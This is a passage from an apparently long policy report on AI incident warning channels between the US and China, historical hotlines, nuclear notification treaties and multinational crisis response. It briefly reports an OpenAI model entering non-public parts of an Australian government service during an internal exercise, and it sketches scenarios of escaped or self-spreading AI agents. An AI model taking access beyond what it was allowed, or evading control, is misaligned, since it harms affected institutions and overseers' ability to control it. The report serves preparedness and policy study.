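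Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on guardrails for AI safety. But AsiaOne mentions agreed safeguards only for military use, and Xinhua mentions no agreed guardrails, so officials shouldn't rely on the wider claim.

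### What the two governments have not made public

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as that session. As of 17 November, they had not announced a separate date, and neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session.

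EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either government should do after an alert. The Treasury negotiated for the United States and a vice-premier responsible for economic policy negotiated for China, but their offices won't necessarily be the ones handling alerts at all hours. Neither government has announced that the channel is operating, so a third country should plan as though it isn't.

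The lack of agreement on what should trigger a warning is a more serious problem than the lack of a phone number to call. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to use the September talks to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns.

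American experts also disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. The paper objects that this would turn talks about reducing risk into something like an arms-control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo instead wants a mechanism for managing crises. A warning line is compatible with any of these aims, but it would probably take longer to set up if negotiators tied it to limits on AI development. Some Chinese commentators already doubted American motives before the September summit, arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026).

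### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's design

Karson and Koh offer the most detailed public plan for the channel. They call their recommendations provisional and base them on seven principles.

1. Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
2. The channel carries only technical facts about incidents, and both sides use it regularly when there is no emergency.
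3. Participation is voluntary. The channel creates no enforceable duties and gives neither side a special advantage.
4. It covers shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Incidents that one government blames on the other go elsewhere.
5. Both governments formally recognise it, fund it and provide for its renewal.
6. Civilian agencies run it.
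7. The two governments can later widen its scope or admit other countries.

The State Department could be the American host, with technical support from CAISI, the US AI security institute, which is the government's main contact with the leading AI companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees security assessments of AI models. Karson and Koh also suggest that the Cyberspace Administration could lead, so that warnings reach technical staff sooner. The foreign ministry has more diplomatic experience but less expertise in AI.

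One proposal defines an incident much more narrowly than most reporting laws do. It has to be a distinct event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, so a slow decline in a model's performance doesn't count. *Incident reporting* instead proposes numerical thresholds. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. An engineer could apply these thresholds quickly. But $200,000 is so low that governments could receive too many reports of ordinary fraud and factory stoppages, while the theft of model weights might never qualify if nobody had yet misused them. Thresholds work better as a supplement to a short list of events that always require a warning.

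The institute proposes three tiers, which determine when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. The tiers draw on concepts from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Forum's slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish between the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge, the formal reporting of a qualifying incident, and the response. The table shows one way to build a channel on that distinction. Its examples and timings are illustrative and do not come from the institute.

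| Kind of contact | Example | Possible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | A new method criminals use to get around safeguards | Every month |
| Notification | A criminal group steals the weights of a frontier model | Within hours of confirming the theft |
| Support for a response | An AI agent is spreading across servers in both countries | Technical teams stay in contact until each has contained it |

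Under the institute's principles, governments would use even the third kind of contact only to share information. Each government would decide for itself whether to block a server or shut down a system.

Someone in the country also has to detect the incident and tell the office that runs the channel. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but think waiting for them to mature could take too long. A government can also fail to pass a warning from one agency to another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers safety and rights incidents but not attacks that compromise an AI system. If a government divides the work the same way, the office that learns of stolen model weights may not be the one that communicates with Beijing.

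A later report from the institute, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing forum in addition to emergency communication. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks can last if they are regular, keep to a narrow subject and produce practical results. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. An emergency line should therefore keep working even when the regular meetings stop.

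### Lines that worked and lines nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The line opened in August 1963 and carried typed messages rather than speech, because text couldn't be misheard and gave both sides time to translate and think. Operators at each end tested it every hour.

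The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why. The short message explained something Soviet forces could see for themselves and gave them a reason not to react, and Johnson didn't have to settle who was at fault before sending it.

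The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, are a better model for AI than a direct line between leaders. Their staff work around the clock and handle routine notices, such as those for missile launches, so an urgent message can be sent and received without involving either president. The American centre is in the State Department and has a department official as director and an active-duty military officer as deputy, according to Karson and Koh. They suggest that an AI centre could have a State Department director and a deputy from CAISI.

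In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents too. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but an accusation leaves the recipient little to do except deny it, which supports the institute's idea of keeping blame out of the channel. Routine notices have lasted longer. When Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped the treaty's notifications but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement. Both countries still wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack.

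US–China hotlines have a worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. China did not use it during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023.

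In some of these cases, China probably chose not to respond because it wanted to show displeasure, and taking a call could have looked like forgiving the other side. Another common explanation is that Chinese officials can't speak for the government until its leaders have agreed on a position. A written system could partly solve both problems. The duty officer would only have to confirm that a message had arrived, which commits the government to nothing. The officer could then pass the message to technical staff while the leaders decided what to say.

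This history supports the institute's second principle best. The lines that worked were used regularly, so operators noticed faults and staff knew what a normal message looked like. The sixth principle has less support, because the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected political leaders, not armed forces. Karson and Koh may still be right that civilian agencies are less exposed to political disputes than armed forces, but they acknowledge that no US–China channel is immune.

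The fourth principle would be hard to follow in the first hours of an incident. If an AI agent is attacking power companies, nobody may know whether it escaped from a laboratory or a foreign government sent it. A government that waits to find out will send the warning too late. It would do better to send the technical facts at once and pass the question of blame to diplomats if evidence points to the other state.

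A warning can also reach the right country without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar crews briefly took for a possible missile attack, and Russian officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. When governments test a channel for AI incident warnings, they should therefore confirm that the message reaches the organizations that would need it, such as hospitals or network operators.

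### The rule Chernobyl produced

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation two days later, and Swedish officials asked Moscow about it. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. By then, people in neighbouring countries had lost more than two days in which they might have kept children indoors or cows off contaminated grass.

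Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force in October 1986. It covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the IAEA, every country that is or may be physically affected. The IAEA then informs other governments.

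The notice has to give the time, exact location and nature of the accident. As information becomes available, the state must also report the known or assumed cause, how the accident is likely to develop, the weather, radiation measurements and steps to protect the public. It has to keep this information up to date and answer reasonable requests for more. Each country names an authority and a contact point that others can reach at any hour. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

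Several of these terms would suit AI. A state must warn others when a release is likely, without waiting for proof of injury abroad, and it must warn every country in danger, not just its most important rival. The contact points and updates would work for stolen model weights much as they do for a damaged reactor.

AI incidents can be harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents. Wind carried fallout from Chernobyl to Sweden, but a country may see no sign that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model until the model causes damage. The source government may not know either, because a private company has the evidence. Nuclear officials can use the weather to estimate which countries fallout will reach next, but a stolen model can run anywhere someone rents a server. If copies are running in several countries, knowing the exact location of one may be of little use.

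Information about an AI incident can also be more dangerous to share than a warning about a radioactive cloud, because a full account of how an AI agent broke into a bank could help someone repeat the attack. And AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, whose staff receive notices, check them and pass them on.

The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Later research suggested it had been released in Russia's southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident there was the cause, and no government gave notice of one. A binding AI convention could have the same weakness, so the institute's voluntary design may give up less than it seems to. Its greater drawback is that a voluntary line between two countries gives other countries no right to a warning.

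### What other countries would hear

Third countries benefit from a US–China channel even if they never receive a message through it. If the two governments can tell a malfunction from an attack, they are less likely to clash, which reduces the risk to trade and shipping. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the channel could set a precedent for other countries.

But a warning between Washington and Beijing may not protect the people in danger. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health-insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that patient records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes. A US–China line would not have helped, because the affected country was Australia. In a worse case, the two governments might agree to keep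 a shared danger quiet while hospitals elsewhere remained exposed.

A country with enough influence could instead negotiate its own agreement with the United States, China or both. But connecting every pair of 20 countries would take 190 separate communication lines (20 × 19 ÷ 2), compared with 20 if each connected to a shared centre.

AI security institutes could provide that centre. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Kenya. Their specialists have tested AI models together and could judge a technical warning faster than most diplomats could. To run an emergency desk as well as test models, though, an institute would need night staff, secure messaging and legal permission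 to share company data.

China is not a member of the network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the member institutes. The network could begin by sending the association public safety advice and asking it to confirm receipt, without giving it access to confidential tests.

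The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, but neither was set up to pass on urgent warnings. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents is a more practical starting point. Since 2024, more than 100 governments have named diplomatic or technical contacts for it, and the UN sends messages to check that they respond. Adding an AI contact to each entry would be far cheaper than creating an agency. But a directory doesn't compel anyone to send a warning, and a sensitive message sent to more than 100 recipients would soon leak.

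| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | What a third country gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China line | Fast contact between the two leading AI powers | Politics can close it | A lower risk of a clash, but no promised warning |
| Network of AI institutes | Technical skill and some existing trust | China is outside it, and it is not an emergency service | Useful warnings for members, while others depend on a member to pass them on |
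| UN directory | Nearly every government could join | Slow to agree on rules, and poor at keeping secrets | A known contact and broad public advice |

These arrangements can work together. The United States and China could exchange sensitive details privately and promise to send basic protective advice to any affected country within a set time, such as 12 hours. The institutes could then explain the advice to their members, and the UN contacts could pass it on to all other countries. Without that promise, countries may depend for warnings on whichever large power they are closest to. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July 2026. Those countries could ask for incident warnings under their partnerships.

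### Why a government might keep quiet

A warning can reveal secrets. If the United States tells China that an unreleased model has escaped its controls, China learns that the model exists and roughly what it can do. It may also learn how quickly American monitors noticed. A fixed form reduces this risk because the duty officer doesn't have to decide under pressure how much to disclose. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. A sender can name the harmful behaviour and the systems at risk without describing the model's design. In a few cases even that may reveal too much, and the government can send only the protective advice.

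Deception is harder to rule out. A government could invent an incident to make a rival shut down a useful system, or call a deliberate attack a malfunction. But the recipient can take some precautions before it is sure a warning is true. Suppose searching hospital networks would cost $2 million and prevent $50 million of damage if the warning is true. The search is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 4% chance of being true. Disconnecting the networks for a day might cost $30 million and prevent the same damage, so that chance should be above 60% before the government disconnects them.

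A government that receives a warning should start with easy checks and ask for evidence before it takes more demanding steps. Digital fingerprints of harmful files, or the addresses of servers involved in an attack, let the recipient test part of the story without trusting the sender. Accepting a notice shouldn't mean accepting the sender's explanation. If a government says its AI agent malfunctioned, the recipient can block the agent first and investigate that claim later. A false notice also hurts the sender, because its next real one will get a slower response.

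Lawyers may worry that a warning amounts to an admission of fault. The sending government may not yet know the cause, and the company involved may face lawsuits. The channel's rules should state that a notice is not an admission of responsibility, much as the European Commission has assured companies about their own incident reports. This would stop a state from presenting the notice as a confession, but investigators could still use the facts in the notice to find other evidence. The sending government can avoid most of the problem by describing what happened in the first notice without saying why.

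China might also demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things. They see signs of this in American concern about Mythos Preview and in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, adds that American state laws and Chinese frameworks both require fast reporting of serious incidents. Shared fear doesn't guarantee an answer, though. China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 even though both governments had good reason to avoid an accident at sea.

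### A model first notice

The first notice should fit on one page and go out within about two hours of the decision to warn, even if parts of it are still blank. In the hypothetical case below, criminals have stolen a model from a company in country A and are using it to attack hospitals.

| Field | Model entry |
|---|---|
| Sender and reference | Country A, AI incident desk. Notice 1 of case 2027-014. Duty officer's name, telephone number and secure address |
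| Status | Real incident, not an exercise. Still continuing |
| Times (UTC) | Company detected the theft on 3 March at 06:40. Notice sent at 09:15 |
| AI system | Name, version and developer. A general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws |
| What happened | Unknown people copied the model weights. At least one copy is attacking hospital booking systems |
| How sure we are | Theft confirmed. Link to the hospital attacks probable. Number of copies unknown |
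| Countries involved | Affected hospitals in A and B. Server in C. Other countries may be at risk |
| Action so far | The company has closed the stolen account. It cannot switch off the copies |
| What to do now | Search booking systems for the attached server addresses. Isolate any that have contacted them. Keep paper appointment lists ready |
| Request | Confirm receipt within one hour. Ask the operator in C to preserve its records |
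| Who may see this | Pass the advice to any hospital or government. Keep the server addresses within security teams |
| Legal status | Sent to help protect the public. Not an admission of responsibility |
| Next update | 3 March at 15:00, even if there is no news |

"How sure we are" may be the most important field. The recipient can prepare for a probable attack if the notice labels it as probable, but an official under pressure will be tempted to leave out anything uncertain. The sender should correct errors openly in the next update, using the same reference number, so that nobody acts on an old version.

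The sender should leave out:

- working attack code, or instructions for getting around the model's safeguards
- the weights, the model's design and the company's unrelated business secrets
- victims' names and medical details
- guesses about motive, or accusations against another government
- intelligence sources and methods
- demands about trade, sanctions or anything else unrelated to the incident

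If no confirmation arrives within an hour, the duty officer should try a second route agreed in advance, such as the embassy or the other country's cybersecurity agency. A government outside the US–China channel can adopt the same form now, without waiting for an invitation to join. It can test the form by sending a neighbour a practice notice next month and timing how long the advice takes to reach a hospital's night manager.

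## Responding together once a crisis has begun

Officials usually have to act on a warning before anyone knows the cause. No international body can take charge of an AI emergency, so the affected governments have to divide the work among themselves and the company that runs the system. They can agree on most of that division in advance.

### Who does what

The table lists the tasks in the order they usually begin, though several will overlap.

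| Task | Who can act | What a government can't do without the company |
|---|---|---|
| Name a lead | The company's home government, and each affected government for its own services | Reach the engineers who can change the system |
| Establish the facts | The company, its customers, cybersecurity agencies and AI security institutes | See the system's records, recent changes and full list of customers |
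| Limit the harm | The company, regulators, and the hospitals and banks that use the system | Restore an earlier version or turn off one function |
| Keep essential services running | Hospitals, banks, health ministries and central banks | Find out how long the backups will have to last |
| Inform the public | Ministers, regulators and the company | Confirm the cause or the number of people affected |
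| End the emergency | Each government on its own territory | Check that the repair has reached every customer |

The company's home government should normally deal with the company, while each government manages the response in its own hospitals and banks. Otherwise a few engineers may have to answer questions from many ministries while they try to repair the system. The agency leading the home government's response also needs legal powers. The Future Society points out that AI security institutes have the most technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and that they could lose companies' voluntary cooperation if they gained them. Regulators have these powers but often lack the expertise. A cybersecurity or emergency agency could therefore lead, with an institute's staff advising it.

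Officials first need to know whether the harm is still spreading, who can stop it and who else uses the same system. Even finding the right company may take time. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial firms. A hacker allegedly stole customers' data with tools built on Chinese models, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Investigators of such an attack might need records from companies in two countries.

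If a company has published a model's weights, officials have to approach everyone who runs a copy. Curi reports that a US proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

Stopping a fault doesn't repair the damage it has already done. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines and hospitals had problems for days.

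Countries may also disagree about when the danger is over. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. The United States cleared it to fly again in November 2020, the European Union in January 2021 and China in December 2021. Governments can end an AI emergency on different dates too, but each should tell the others which tests the repaired system has passed.

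### An invented case over 72 hours

Suppose a company in country A makes an AI agent that hospitals and payment firms in five countries use for routine work. An update makes the agent mistake similar records for duplicates and cancel one of them. If two patients with the same surname need the same medicine, the agent may cancel one order. It also cancels some card payments because they are for the same amount as another payment.

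| Hours after the update | What happens | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Pharmacists in B notice missing orders, and shops in C report failed payments | Hospitals check urgent medicines by hand. B and C contact the company and A's incident desk |
| 3–6 | The company confirms the fault, and A warns the other countries | A leads on the company. Each government names one person to run its own response |
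| 6–12 | The company says it needs until hour 18 to restore the earlier version | The five governments decide which functions to stop, and where |
| 12–24 | Politicians in B demand a ban. The earlier version returns at hour 18 | The governments issue the same basic advice and hold a joint press conference |
| 24–48 | The agent works, but the orders it cancelled are still missing | Hospitals rebuild their lists, starting with medicines that patients can't safely miss |
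| 48–72 | A full day passes without a wrong cancellation | A, B, C and E end the emergency. D waits for two hospitals to finish checking |

The governments face their hardest decision at hour 6, when they can leave the agent running, shut it down, or ask the company to require staff approval for every cancellation. The next table shows invented costs for each option across all five countries until hour 18.

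| Option for hours 6–18 | Hospitals | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $240 million | $60 million |
| Require staff to approve cancellations | $72 million | $108 million |
| Shut the agent down | $120 million | $300 million |

Shutting the agent down everywhere would cost $420 million, compared with $300 million for leaving it alone. Most of the $420 million comes from payments, because the agent also screens them for fraud, and without it firms would have to hold many payments to check them by hand. The cheapest combination, restricting the agent in hospitals and leaving it running in payments, would cost $132 million.

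Only the company can restrict the agent. If it doesn't cooperate, the governments' best choice is to disconnect the hospitals and leave payments running, at a cost of $180 million. These cost estimates don't include deaths. A patient who misses a dose of insulin could die within hours, so ministers should stop automatic cancellations in hospitals even if that costs more. Ministers wouldn't have exact figures at hour 6, but hospitals and payment firms could estimate in advance what a day without the agent would cost.

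Suppose that at hour 12 B's government orders networks to block the company's servers. The repair comes from those servers, so B's hospitals won't receive the earlier version at hour 18. The block also affects B's largest payment firm, which handles cards for shops in D, so those shops lose sales even though D's government has banned nothing.

Customers who lose the agent may also overload its competitors. Suppose a rival agent handles 300,000 tasks an hour and can handle at most 400,000, and each of the five countries would need to move 100,000 tasks an hour to it. If only B switches, the rival can complete all the work. If three countries switch, it receives 600,000 tasks an hour and can complete only two-thirds of them. Its existing customers, who were unaffected by the original fault, could lose a third of their service. If the five countries instead agree to move only hospital work,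 at 20,000 tasks an hour each, the rival can handle all of it.

A fast ban may still be right if the company won't answer or if its agent is attacking other systems. In those cases, the government should tell its partners before it acts, allow repairs during the ban and set a date for the ban to expire. Bans can also discourage governments from warning others. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, although the variant had already spread beyond the region. A government that expects similar restrictions after reporting an AI fault has a reason to delay its report.

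### What national plans provide

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security once, in a list of things for officials to monitor (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Its categories of emergency include cyber, data and information security incidents, but not AI incidents as such. The plan has a reputation as the first to prepare for AI disasters, and Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* describes it as listing AI security as a potential national disaster. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes a similar view, but the Chinese text supports a narrower reading.

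The Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to those digital incidents, while the health commission handles medical emergencies. Both might have a claim to lead if an AI fault disrupted hospitals. The plan is clearer about procedure. Officials must immediately report any event that could become a major emergency, whatever its current grade, and should normally hold the first press conference on a major emergency within 24 hours. Whoever activates a response also ends it. National and local governments share the costs according to their responsibilities. The plan contains little about foreign governments beyond a line encouraging exchanges between emergency teams.

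China has also adopted a more specific guide for companies that provide generative AI. It was adopted on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide covers data leaks and attacks on models as well as harmful content, and sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, business losses and social harm. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The guide also calls for response teams and regular drills.

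The EU has a stronger system for working across borders, though it was built for cybersecurity. Under the EU's 2025 cyber-crisis blueprint, national technical teams exchange evidence through one network, and senior officials from national cyber authorities coordinate through another, called EU-CyCLONe. In the most serious cases, ministers and ambassadors take over through the Council's general crisis arrangements. This structure could cover an AI fault that disrupts computer systems, but it might not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require providers to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, and to fine providers that refuse.

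The United States also relies mainly on arrangements for cyber incidents. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. That division suits an attack better than a faulty update, which has no attacker to pursue. In January 2025 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's response manuals and to the equipment and training of response teams. These measures help agencies work with willing companies, but they give no agency a general power to order a company to restore an older model.

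Australia has a national crisis framework and is considering how AI fits into it. Open Forum argues that AI incidents should have their own category and plan. A separate plan would be most useful for questions that a general framework leaves open, such as who may ask a foreign company to restrict its model. The plan doesn't need new rules for moving patients or distributing cash.

### What crisis exercises have tested

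Many organisations have never tested their response plans. Experts at The Future Society's meeting contrasted this with aviation and nuclear safety, where exercises are compulsory and routine. They warned that staff forget procedures and that changes in AI can make those procedures obsolete.

CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours responding to a simulated security incident in an AI system. The exercise helped the agency write its guide to sharing information.

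In April 2025 another exercise in Washington began with unclear intelligence that a leading laboratory might have lost control of an AI system. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that participants struggled to verify information, coordinate and choose a proportionate response. One remarked that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute concludes that existing crisis procedures may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats.

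The exercise somewhat supports that conclusion, but one scenario that combined so many unusual events can't show how agencies would handle a simpler failure. The institute also didn't report how long decisions took or whether a different procedure would have worked better.

Members of the US House of Representatives have also practised responding to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, in a war game hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The game dealt with a hostile attack during a conflict, so it offers less guidance for an accident in which the two governments might need to help each other.

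Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after a disaster, according to Curi. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Many industry insiders told her in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, though OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which may help the companies influence new laws but won't by itself restore service at a hospital.

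The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, plans exercises on AI risks to finance. Japan's finance minister described the plan on 16 October, but the group had not set a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Sellers (2026) notes in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the scenarios resemble the cyber disasters insurers have modelled for years.

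Organisers could make the invented hospital case a better test by inviting the company that runs the agent, a payment firm, a hospital night manager and officials from a country outside the G7. They could measure how long it takes to reach someone who can restrict the agent, and whether the hospital receives the right advice. They could then repeat the exercise six months later to check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

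### Can a crisis produce an agreement?

Governments that manage an emergency together may find it easier to agree on rules afterwards. In a Chatham House study, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only once a crisis makes inaction too costly. They don't want a crisis and call their approach second-best. Their evidence comes from published research, expert interviews and three past crises.

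| Crisis | Scale | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in asset value lost | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers and coordinated through the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and about $8 billion in losses | Companies and cyber experts shared information informally | Stronger national cyber authorities but little new international machinery |
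| COVID-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths, and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths | Countries mostly acted separately | A pandemic agreement with few firm commitments |

According to the study, the financial response worked comparatively well because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once and experts understood how it spread. Central banks already existed and had the authority to act quickly. But poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, even though the crisis hurt them too.

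The WannaCry ransomware attack was a narrower problem than COVID-19. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain's National Health Service still lost £92 million. Some of its hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. During COVID-19, by contrast, governments disputed the origin of the disease, experts became politically divisive, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

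Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers equally, people already trust the relevant experts, and organisations exist to coordinate the response. The study uses three cases chosen for their variety, so it can't show how often this happens. The 2008 financial crisis also didn't fully meet the condition of equal harm, because Canada's and China's banks avoided the failures seen in the United States and Europe. Their governments joined the reforms anyway, so equal harm may matter less than the study suggests.

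Other shocks have produced weaker results. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, governments adopted a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed tightening the main nuclear-safety treaty, but in 2015 the treaty's members settled for a non-binding declaration. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to many calls for better preparation but no new treaty. The study itself cites climate change as a global danger that has not produced an adequate response.

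Frightened governments can also agree to bad rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations quickly added people to a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, whose assets member states had to freeze. Those listed had no independent way to challenge the decision. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measure against one of them, Yassin Kadi, partly because he had no chance to answer the evidence. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases.

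Governments have sometimes reached agreement without a disaster, as they did with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The study's claim is easier to defend if it means only that a crisis can provide an opportunity to cooperate, which prepared governments are more likely to use well. Cooperation may be harder after an AI crisis. If an American model fails and most of the victims are abroad, the harm will be unequal and governments will have someone to blame. The aftermath could then look more like that of COVID-19 than that of the financial crisis.

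### What to prepare before the next crisis

Most of the study's recommendations would be useful even if no treaty followed. Governments should give AI security institutes formal crisis duties and enough money to carry them out. They should also create emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, with courts and legislatures able to prevent misuse. The study also recommends private lines between governments, faster channels between companies and officials, joint investigations and regular exercises.

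Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to build kill switches, as well as circuit breakers that interrupt a model when it starts to produce certain dangerous output. They also recommend outside monitoring of model behavior and investment in tools such as chips that report how people use them. Companies should agree on emergency roles that take priority over competition. Rapid-response teams could begin within the network of AI institutes or among allies that already share intelligence.

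The study's most distinctive proposal is to draft treaties before there is enough support to adopt them. Governments would agree on the scope, main duties and enforcement, but leave some parts adjustable to fit the crisis. They could also agree on red lines that would trigger particular measures, such as mandatory reports if AI helped someone design a biological weapon. Existing organisations would do as much of the enforcement as possible.

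The study's main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, cooling chemicals that warm the climate. Governments had proposed draft texts years earlier and could build on them once enough countries were willing. This supports drafting early, but the amendment did not follow a sudden disaster. The treaties that followed Chernobyl are a closer precedent for the proposal, because the IAEA had published guidelines on warnings and emergency assistance before the reactor exploded.

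Governments may find some common ground with China. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator, proposes international protocols for catastrophic risks. These could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. Negotiators would still have to decide who could order a halt and on what evidence, which are the hardest questions to settle during an emergency.

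An agreement on emergency help would be easier to start with, because it need not limit anyone's AI development and governments can adapt the 1986 nuclear assistance convention. Under that convention, a country in trouble specifies the help it needs and normally directs the work on its territory. Other countries must promptly decide whether they can help, and may offer assistance free or ask for repayment. An AI version could add rules on who may see hospital records and when visiting specialists must delete their copies.

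### Help for countries without technical teams

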